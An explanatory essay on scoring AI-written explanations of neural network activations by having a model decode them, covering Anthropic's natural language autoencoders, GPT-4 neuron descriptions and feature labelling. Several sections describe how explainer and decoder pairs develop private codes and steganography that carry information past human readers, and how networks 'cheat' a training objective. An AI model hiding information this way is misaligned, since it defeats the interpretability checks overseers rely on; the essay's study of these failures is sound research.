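# When One Model Writes and Decodes Its Own Explanation: What the Test Shows and What It Misses

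## How self-decoding works and how it can mislead

Self-decoding is a way to test an explanation of a neural network. A model writes the explanation, and then the same model, or a copy of it, tries to recover what the explanation describes, using only the text. The more it recovers, the higher the explanation scores.

A large language model such as Claude or ChatGPT turns text into numbers and passes them through dozens of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the network holds at one layer and one position in the text. It contains much of what the network has computed by that point, in a form people can't read. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, increasingly use language models to describe activations in plain English. This produces many fluent descriptions, and researchers need a test because they have no easy way to tell which are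 right. Checking by hand is slow, and for most activations nobody knows the correct description.

The explainer is the model that writes the explanation. The decoder is the model or person that reads it and tries to recover or predict what it describes. Using a model as the decoder is appealing because every explanation gets a score and nobody has to label anything, but it is hard to work out what the score means.

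### The steps of the test

The test starts from a state, which can be an activation, the firing pattern of a single neuron, or the answer a model is about to give. The explainer takes the state as input and writes a text. The decoder then estimates the state from the text, and a score measures how closely the estimate matches the original.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a prominent current example at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Their explainer, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English text. Their decoder, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. Both begin as copies of the model under study, and training then adjusts them together to bring the returned vector closer to the original. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

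FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average leaves an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor leaves 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

That formula does not include the English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

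### True, sufficient, usable

An adequate explanation is true of the thing it explains, sufficient for someone to recover that thing from it, and usable by its intended reader. An explanation can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. A decoding score measures only sufficiency, and only for the decoder used in the test.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use an invented example to distinguish an explanation's sufficiency for reconstruction from its truth. Suppose an explanation makes two claims about a state: that it responds to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry", and that it marks the model's choice to soften bad news. The vocabulary claim alone may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, which is the one a safety researcher would care about,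 would not lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording shifted the reconstructed vector.

In an intervention, a researcher changes the model's internal state and watches what the model does. In an earlier experiment on an Anthropic model, researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if the label "Texas" had been wrong, so it tested the label in a way that a reconstruction score does not.

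A high score can be very weak evidence that an explanation is true, even if true statements usually help a decoder more than false ones. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) got nearly equal reconstruction from a system whose claims were almost all implausible.

Usability brings in the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a pile of intercepted, encrypted messages. In classical information theory the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To an ordinary reader they contain almost none. So Xu and colleagues define information relative to a class of readers, which they write V:

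information for V = (uncertainty of the best reader in V without the text) − (uncertainty of the best reader in V with the text)

If V includes every possible reader, this reduces to Shannon's mutual information, the classical measure in bits. If V is narrower, the same text can give one class of readers a lot of usable information and another class none. Decrypting a message then creates usable information, which the classical theory rules out. An explanation is therefore sufficient only relative to a particular class of readers.

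Even an explanation that is useful to a reader may not be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as standard training of a natural language autoencoder continues, its explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more and more unsupported details.

### An example with four names

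In a toy case, a hidden state is one of four equally likely names: Ada, Ben, Cleo or Dov. Identifying the name takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The explainer receives the name and writes a one-word explanation, but it always writes the wrong name, following a fixed swap. The decoder has learned the same swap and reverses it to recover the right name. An outside reader who takes the word literally gets the wrong name.

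| Hidden name | Explanation | Partner's answer | Outside reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | "Ben" | Ada | Ben |
| Ben | "Ada" | Ben | Ada |
| Cleo | "Dov" | Cleo | Dov |
| Dov | "Cleo" | Dov | Cleo |

Every explanation in the table is false, yet the partner is right every time and recovers both bits, so the self-decoding score is perfect. The outside reader gets every answer wrong, which is worse than the 25% accuracy expected from blind guessing.

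The text does contain the information, just as the encrypted messages contain the plans. If the outside reader is told that the written name is always wrong, they can rule it out and guess among the other three, which gives 33% accuracy and log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The reader needs to know the swap itself to get the remaining 1.58 bits.

An honest pair and a swapping pair both get a perfect score, so training that rewards only recovery does not favor the honest one. More generally, Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any reconstruction score stays the same if every text is relabelled consistently and the decoder undoes the relabelling.

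Suppose instead that Ada is the hidden name 70% of the time, each of the other three names is hidden 10% of the time, and the explainer writes nothing. A decoder that knows these frequencies answers "Ada" every time and is right 70% of the time.

The decoder would have scored 70% without any explainer, so the gain over that no-explanation baseline is zero. Reported without the baseline, 70% looks respectable, especially beside the 25% one might expect with four options. A good explanation could have added at most 30 percentage points. The frequencies leave about 1.36 bits of uncertainty about the name, and the blank page removes none of it.

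Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, write the baseline as a subtraction. If X is the input, R the explanation and Y the answer to recover, then the value of R is

performance at predicting Y from X and R − performance at predicting Y from X alone

The subtraction can also be too generous. For the question of where to keep personal mushrooms fresh, the explanation "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" raises accuracy because it gives the decoder the answer, "refrigerator", but it gives no reason for that answer. Two older accuracy-based measures gave such restatements quite high scores. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each explanation with a bare restatement of the question and answer, and credit only what the explanation adds.

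The right baseline depends on what the explanation is supposed to contribute. FVE uses the average activation as its baseline, which is easy to beat because anything that distinguishes an activation from the average raises the score, including the general topic of the page. Denamganaï uses a more demanding baseline, measuring how well the reader does when given evidence from a different case. In tests where a language model had to rank a true account above false ones, it scored 0.60 with mismatched evidence, against 0.5 for chance, because something in the candidate accounts helped the model identify the true one.

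### Shared priors, private codes and steganography

The 70% case shows the effect of a shared prior, meaning knowledge or guessing habits that the explainer and decoder have in common. A shared prior lets the decoder succeed without being told the answer. Real models have very large shared priors. Two copies of one model assign the same probabilities to the next word after the same opening, so a decoder can fill in much of what a vague explanation leaves out.

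The fixed swap is a private code, which is wording that the decoder relies on even though its ordinary meaning is false or irrelevant. The philosopher David Lewis described the underlying mechanism in his signalling games, where a sender sees a state, a receiver sees only the sender's signal, and both benefit when the receiver acts correctly. The signal means whatever the two players have settled on. English words already have meanings, but two models can drift away from those meanings when their reward depends only on each other.

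*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) demonstrates this in small synthetic worlds, built from fixed templates with slots to fill, where the true content of every activation was known exactly. Dingeto trained the verbalizer and reconstructor together in the standard way, then flipped individual claims to see which ones the reconstruction depended on. In all five runs, the pair developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One of these codes was in a slot whose value the activation could not have contained, so that part of the sentence served only to pass information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor. With a reader that had never trained on the pair's texts, the measured dependence on the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while dependence on true claims persisted. If the new reader had simply been worse at reconstruction, dependence on true claims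 should have fallen too.

Steganography, the broader term, means carrying information in a text beyond what an ordinary reader sees. The visible text may still be true. Suppose the explainer in the toy case correctly writes "Ada", but adds a full stop only when the name came from a question. The outside reader learns the right name but doesn't suspect that the punctuation also encodes whether it came from a question.

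None of this requires intent. A shared prior is overlapping knowledge. Private codes and steganography can arise because training strengthens whatever raises the score, and a false word that helps the decoder raises the score just as a true one does. Dingeto states that his label describes what the wording does and implies "no intentional stance". Whether a model might one day hide information on purpose is a separate question, and a decoding score could not show whether the hiding was intentional.

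### A photograph hidden in a map

The best-known early case comes from *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017), which studied CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn images of one kind into images of another. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network drew a map from a photograph, and a second network drew a photograph from that map. They were trained so that the map would pass for a real one and the second photograph would match the original. The second requirement was meant to force the first network to draw an informative map.

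A map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many different photographs fit the same map. The original photograph therefore cannot be recovered from the map alone, yet the networks returned photographs nearly identical to the originals.

One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the same area as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstructed photograph. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast of the map, they found fine variation in regions that had looked empty. They then added noise that changed the map by about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, and it disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction, while smooth, large-scale noise had little effect. So most of the information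 used to recover the photograph was in a faint, fine-grained signal, and the map's visible streets and buildings contributed little.

The second network had adapted too. As training went on, it took a smaller hidden signal to produce a given photograph, so the decoder was becoming more sensitive to that signal. Chu and colleagues write that the model learns to "cheat" (their quotation marks), and they attribute this to the training objective.

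English text has less room for hidden information than a picture with thousands of pixels, but synonyms, word order and punctuation can still carry some. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list steganography among the failures they might have expected from their own system. The closest equivalent to JPEG compression for text is a paraphrase test, which rewords the explanation while keeping its meaning and checks whether the decoder still succeeds.

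### How independent is the decoder?

If a model's success at decoding its own explanation proves little, the obvious remedy is to use a different decoder. Decoders differ in how much they share with the explainer, and the following list runs roughly from least to most independent.

| Decoder | What it shares with the explainer |
|---|---|
| The same weights | All knowledge, habits of wording and blind spots |
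| Jointly trained copies | Their starting point, and a history of being rewarded together |
| A separately trained model from the same base | The original training data and much of what came of it |
| A model from another family | Much of the public web, and similar design and training methods |
| A person | Ordinary language and general knowledge |

The list is ordered by overall similarity, which fits some dangers better than others. For private codes, jointly trained copies are the worst choice on the list, even though their weights have drifted apart, because joint training put pressure on them to invent such a code. A model that reads its own text without joint training has had no particular pressure to do so.

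Cross-model decoding avoids much of this problem by using a decoder that has different weights and never trained with the explainer. A model from another family has had no chance to learn the pair's swap. Denamganaï used such decoders on two released autoencoders and found signs of private conventions in one.

A shared prior is harder to avoid, because models from different companies are trained on many of the same pages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. In one case,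 a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though they have no publicly stated connection.

Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together perfectly. The paper offers overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible explanations, but the correlations alone do not show how much each contributes.

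Training data does overlap, at least in public datasets. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that two widely used collections, FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, share 9.19 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Turkish text alone. Both are filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The amount of overlap varies. In the same comparison, two Arabic collections share 9.16 billion tokens, while another pair shares only 0.41 billion. Researchers could in principle use such differences when choosing a decoder, if developers published what they trained on.

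How much does a change of family buy? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on fixed claims, some true and some false, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. That is a simpler job than decoding an explanation, but the arithmetic carries over. If the two readers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

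rate of shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two readers each accept one false claim in five and their errors are independent, they will both accept 4% of false claims. That rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families using one type of readout from the models' activations. At 0.26, their average across families, it is 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each reader's error rate from 20% to 15% lowers it to 6.8%, so in this example improving both readers helps more than choosing them from different families. In the study's data, pairing readers from different families rather than the same one lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with that readout, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

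So a decoder from another model family protects well against a code that two models invented together, but poorly against anything that models in general have in common. A person has even less in common with the model that wrote the explanation, and is usually its intended reader. But people also have priors, and anyone who knows that the answer is Ada seven times in ten can score 70% with a blank explanation by always guessing Ada.

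## Neuron descriptions written and scored by GPT-4

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the best-known early use of self-decoding on a language model. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model, and then used GPT-4 again to test the descriptions.

A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network's layers. For each token of text, it produces a single number, called its activity. A person can learn from a good description which tokens make that number large. GPT-4 was both explainer and decoder, but it described another model's state.

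### Explain, simulate, score

The researchers first ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and drew on the 20 that activated the neuron most strongly, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a summary written for a university class. GPT-4 received such texts token by token, with the neuron's activity beside each token, and wrote a short phrase describing the pattern. To simplify the numbers, the researchers set negative activity values to zero and scaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

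GPT-4 then received only the phrase and a new text, and predicted the neuron's activity on each token. Bills and colleagues call this step simulation. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated guesses score about 0.

Take an invented neuron and a six-token text:

| | In | 2000 | she | left | Rome | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
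| Predicted from "years" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "place names" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The real values average 2, and the predictions from "years" average 1. For each token, the real value's distance from its average is multiplied by the predicted value's distance from its own, and these products add up to 42. The squared distances add up to 66 for the real values and 30 for the predictions, so the correlation is 42/√(66 × 30), or 0.94. The prediction missed "Rome" and was 6 where the real value was 9, but correlation ignores overall scale, so only the first error lowers the score. "Place names" scores 0.13.

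A real score used ten texts, five drawn from those that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a purely random sample would contain little activity to predict.

### What the scores came to

Most descriptions scored poorly. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score in layer 10 of the network was 0.147, and scores were generally lower in deeper layers. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and said that most of them were "not very interesting". Huang, Geiger and colleagues later put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023).

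People hired to write descriptions did better than GPT-4 under the same scorer, but their descriptions also scored low, so GPT-4's writing can't fully explain the low scores. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things and may have no short description. GPT-4 was also an imperfect decoder. Atkinson and Feucht note that it had not reached human quality at simulation, so a good description could score low because GPT-4 predicted badly from it.

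Bills and colleagues also worried about steganography, in which a description might help GPT-4 in ways that people could not follow. They asked people to judge descriptions, and people tended to prefer the ones with higher scores. This is some evidence that the score reflects a description's ordinary meaning, although people can prefer a description that is wrong.

Their most demanding check altered the network. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the predicted activity while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed:

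ablation score = 1 − (change in output when predicted activity replaces real activity) / (change in output when the neuron's average activity replaces it)

If inserting the average shifts the output by 0.010 and inserting the prediction shifts it by 0.004, the ablation score is 0.6. This score has the same form as the FVE and also uses the average as its baseline, but it counts an error only to the extent that the error affects the model's output. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so the researchers used it mainly to validate the correlation score, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

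### Private codes and shared priors

This procedure was unlikely to produce a private code, wording that only GPT-4 could use, because GPT-4's weights stayed fixed and no reward passed from the decoder back to the explainer. A natural language autoencoder lacks this protection because its two halves train together.

A later experiment with an outside decoder supports the defence. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gave GPT-4's descriptions of 400 neurons to Jev, a commercial model from another company that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.197 with the real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's own predictions. If the descriptions had relied on a code private to GPT-4, another company's model should have done worse. However, Jev's maker has not disclosed its training data, which may include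 OpenAI's published results. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among neurons, Jev's score dropped to 0.017, so general knowledge of language added almost nothing without the right description.

A shared prior can still raise the score by filling in what a vague description leaves open. Huang and colleagues point out that more than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One of them reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", and a person can't tell whether that covers mozzarella, or all Italian food. GPT-4 as decoder will probably include roughly the same foods that GPT-4 as explainer would have. If the neuron happens to respond to those foods too, the description scores well even though it never specifies them. A shared guess that is wrong about the neuron lowers the score, which limits this effect.

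Half the texts excite the neuron strongly and half are random, so a decoder can also raise its score just by recognising which texts are on topic. Chen calculated that a predictor given only the neuron's true average activity on each text, with no information about individual tokens, would score 0.288 on the 400 neurons, well above GPT-4's score. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 also came from telling texts apart. A high score on such a mix of texts may therefore show only that the description names the right subject.

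### When a description fits only a correlate

OpenAI warned in 2023 that even a high-scoring description might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it may describe only a correlation. Its example is a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The description "full stops" predicts its activity equally well in both cases.

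The ablation score would not separate the two cases either. If the predicted activity is exactly right, replacing the real activity with it changes nothing, so the description gets a perfect 1 whatever effect the neuron has on the rest of the network. The score penalises wrong predictions that matter, but it can't supply an account of that effect if the description leaves it out.

A description can also be partly wrong about its neuron and keep its score. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The second half is wrong, but the score drops only if a scoring text contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%.

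Huang and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes directly. They sampled 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8 and had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that matched each one. They then put these into sentences and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them.

On average, a neuron was active in 64% of the cases its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron was active. A neuron described as "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on "1959" in one sentence and inactive on "2003" in another. The descriptions were informative, scoring 0.56 on a measure that combines the two percentages, while descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0. But 0.56 is a poor result for the best 0.6% of the collection. Within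 this group, the original score did not help identify the better descriptions (the correlation was −0.1), although a correlation would be hard to detect among scores that range only from 0.8 to 1.

The test is harsh in counting any activity above zero, however faint. OpenAI had said only that descriptions with such scores account for most of a neuron's strongest activity, and a description could do that and still fail this test. This doesn't explain the error on "2003", where the description predicts activity and the neuron has none.

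Huang and colleagues also intervened on the network. Suppose GPT-2 XL is completing "The year after 2023 is", and a researcher sets some neurons to the values they take for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should now answer "2001". They tried such swaps on tasks like converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, with numbers as the one exception.

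Part of the problem may be using single neurons as the unit of explanation, since the researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the behaviour. But swaps worked much more often when they chose neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words, rather than choosing them by their descriptions. The network did contain groups of neurons with the expected effect, and the descriptions were bad at finding them. This is compatible with OpenAI's ablation result, because ablation measures how much harm a wrong prediction of activity does, whereas a swap tests whether the neuron carries the concept named in its description.

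### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Much of the work since 2023 has moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation using a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and it needs a label just as a neuron does.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how the scores change when the network under study has learned nothing. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the trained and the random networks, and had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B write and score labels for 100 features from each.

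In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, but in the smallest models they scored worse. In a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that no token had a stable identity. Scores fell to near chance, which shows that the scorer was not simply giving every label a high score.

The result occurs because random weights still pass along the identity of the input word. Many features of the random networks respond to only one token. The strongest examples for one such feature all contain the word "small", and its label begins "Adjectives describing size". Such a label can predict well, and may even be close to true, but it describes an input word rather than anything the network computed. In the trained networks, later layers also contained features that responded to many different tokens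 and still had well-scored labels. These features are more likely to reflect something learned, but an average over all features hides them. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend running a random network as a baseline for every such score.

### Automated labelling in 2025 and 2026

Labelling has become much cheaper. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Newer pipelines often replace simulation with a yes-or-no task. Heap and colleagues used one called fuzzing, in which the scorer reads a label and a text with some tokens marked, then answers whether the marked tokens fit the label.

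Chen found that the marks on the examples in these tasks can reveal the answer. On Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature labels and their scores, wrong examples had 3.6 marks on average and right ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given how many the wrong examples had, reached 96.9% accuracy, while the language models that read the labels reached 83.8%. When Chen evened out the marks, the accuracy of the one original scorer he could rerun barely changed, so that model apparently hadn't been using the shortcut. Its accuracy is still hard to interpret, because a rule that ignores the label does better on the same items.

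Some scoring formulas have a similar weakness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, 2025) found that many common measures give the same score even after massive changes to the concept labels. Shuffling the labels, as Chen did with Jev, is a simple way to detect this.

Some researchers use different models to write and score explanations, while others use the same one. Two OpenAI models wrote the Neuronpedia labels that Chen compared, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced the stored scores. Heap and colleagues used one Llama model for both jobs. Because no explainer and scorer were trained together, using the same model for both raises more concern about shared priors than about private codes.

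Some newer systems don't use a decoder to predict activity. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model to write a label directly from a feature's direction, using filtered Neuronpedia labels as training targets. A language model then judged whether each new label agreed with the stored one. In the best setting, it found agreement for 56% of 1,000 features sampled from across the dictionary. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, since the stored labels are themselves guesses from example texts. A system trained this way can also learn the mistakes those labels share.

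Other systems use the score to improve the labels, which weakens the defence against private codes. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly revises each description in light of the neuron's activity, and reports much higher correlations than from a single attempt. Heap and colleagues describe a 2024 system that went further by generating several descriptions per neuron and fine-tuning a small Llama model on the top-scoring ones. If a scorer happens to do well with an odd phrase, selection will keep the phrase, and fine-tuning will teach the explainer to use it more often. The pressure towards a private code is still mild compared with training explainer and decoder together on a single score.

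## Anthropic's natural language autoencoder

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder trains its explainer and decoder together on a single score. To keep the text in ordinary English, its developers rely on how they start the training and on a penalty they apply during it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related system at about the same time.

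### Three copies of one model

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for general readers, describes a method that uses three copies of the model under study. One copy, the target, stays frozen and supplies the activations. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

To collect an activation, the researchers run a text through the target, record the vector at one token in one layer, and rescale it to length 1. In the three main Claude systems, that layer is about two-thirds of the way through the network.

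A language model normally converts each input token into a vector, called an embedding, before the first layer processes it. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains one placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's embedding with the activation multiplied by a fixed constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, at most about 500 tokens in all. It never receives the original text, so anything it writes about that text comes from the activation or from guessing.

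The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside a fixed prompt. A learned linear map, plus a constant, then turns its internal vector at the last token into the reconstruction.

The error is the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstruction. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, an activation of (0.6, 0.8) and a reconstruction of (0.5, 0.9) would differ by 0.1 in each place, so the error would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The FVE is calculated from the average of this error over many activations.

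### Training the two halves

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its input is an explanation and its target is the original activation, so the researchers can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The researchers train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning because they have no correct explanations for it to copy. They also can't trace the reconstruction error back through the text to the verbalizer's weights, since picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice. The reward rises as the reconstruction error falls. In the versions built on open models, the verbalizer writes a group of explanations for each activation. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely.

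Training updates both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on every batch. The verbalizer's reward treats the reconstructor as fixed within a step, but the reconstructor has changed by the next step. If the verbalizer happens to use an odd phrase for some kind of activation, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase signals, and the phrase earns a higher reward the next time. The two models could develop a private code this way.

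### Why the explanations stay in English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a fresh copy of the target wrote nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it had never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word. They therefore begin with a warm start, a round of supervised training on example explanations. To make the examples, they cut passages off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a short analysis of each passage. The verbalizer learned to produce the analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

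The prompt for these analyses asks Claude for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. One passage about Korean court politics breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude notes that the name needs finishing and that the story has moved on to the next day's cabinet meeting. Claude is guessing from the passage, without access to the activation. The researchers write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that it introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. When a finished explanation describes what the model expects or is considering, that phrasing comes from the warm start, so it alone is not evidence that the model expects anything.

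During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from its earlier way of writing. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a textbook on training language models, gives the general form:

reward = score − λ × (KL divergence from the reference model)

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of writing a text and the reference model's, averaged over texts the trained model writes. Suppose the trained verbalizer is 1,000 times more likely than the reference to write some garbled text. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with λ at 0.01 the penalty for that text is 0.069. The garbling lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 0.069, so the penalty discourages strange wording without forbidding it.

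The penalty does less to keep explanations true. If the warm-started verbalizer can identify the name Ada from an activation, it will rarely write "Ben", and switching to "Ben" would incur a large penalty. If it can't identify the name, the penalty is about the same for any plausible name. The penalty thus preserves whatever accuracy the warm start produced, which may be very little. Zhang and Turner got their mostly implausible explanations by starting from false statements.

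In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though their reconstruction score (FVE) went up, so anyone judging by that score alone would have thought they were improving.

### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, roughly half the final score of 0.6 to 0.8 reached through reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the FVE rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

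The researchers built five tests to find out whether the explanations also become more informative. In each, they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Results improved with training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 system's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. That system had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. Differences between the target models make this comparison hard to interpret, but it is a reason not to rank explanations of different models by FVE.

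### Rewording explanations and deleting claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden signals by altering explanations and measuring how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating into French each lowered FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow over training. Condensing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered it much more, as did rewriting the explanation to remove contradictions. The researchers expected these larger drops because both edits remove information, and they conclude that there is little evidence of steganography.

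The small losses make it unlikely that much of the signal depends on punctuation, exact wording or order. But a private code in the claims themselves would pass the same tests. If the verbalizer writes "Ben" whenever the name is Ada, the French translation still contains "Ben", and the reconstructor still recovers Ada.

The rewrite that removes contradictions is more relevant to this problem. Two contradictory claims can't both be true, so this rewrite probably deletes some false text. The FVE drops, so either the rewrite also loses true information or the reconstructor was using some of the false claims.

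A separate experiment deleted claims from the explanations one at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out the checkable claims and judged them against the original text. Removing true claims raised the reconstruction error more than removing false ones did. Among false claims, those related to the text mattered more than unrelated ones. This makes sense if a false detail can convey a true theme. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage never mentioned. The claim is false, but it still points the reconstructor towards the right country and subject, so the reward does little to discourage it.

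These are average effects, and they are so noisy in individual transcripts that the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim. Deleting a claim also understates its importance if another sentence repeats it.

False claims about the text were common, but their rate stayed roughly flat during training, whereas unsupported details increased in Lek and colleagues' runs. Writing quality fell steadily, perhaps partly because the reward uses a logarithm of the error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower but the prose was substantially better at the same FVE.

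The researchers found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims that recurred across the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations share most of their context, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so ten repetitions are much weaker evidence than ten independent reports.

All these results concern claims about the input text, which the researchers could check. They say the results do not cover claims about the model's own thinking. They also don't expect the text to stay readable under unlimited training. They think the method would likely degenerate into steganography eventually, given enough optimization pressure, although they have not seen this in their runs.

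### Editing a planned rhyme

If an explanation's words have their ordinary meaning, editing them should change the target's behaviour in a predictable way. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model normally ends its second line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break, before it has written the second line, mentions a rabbit several times.

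The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a direction, Δ, which they added to the target's real activation h at the line break:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

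At that strength and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

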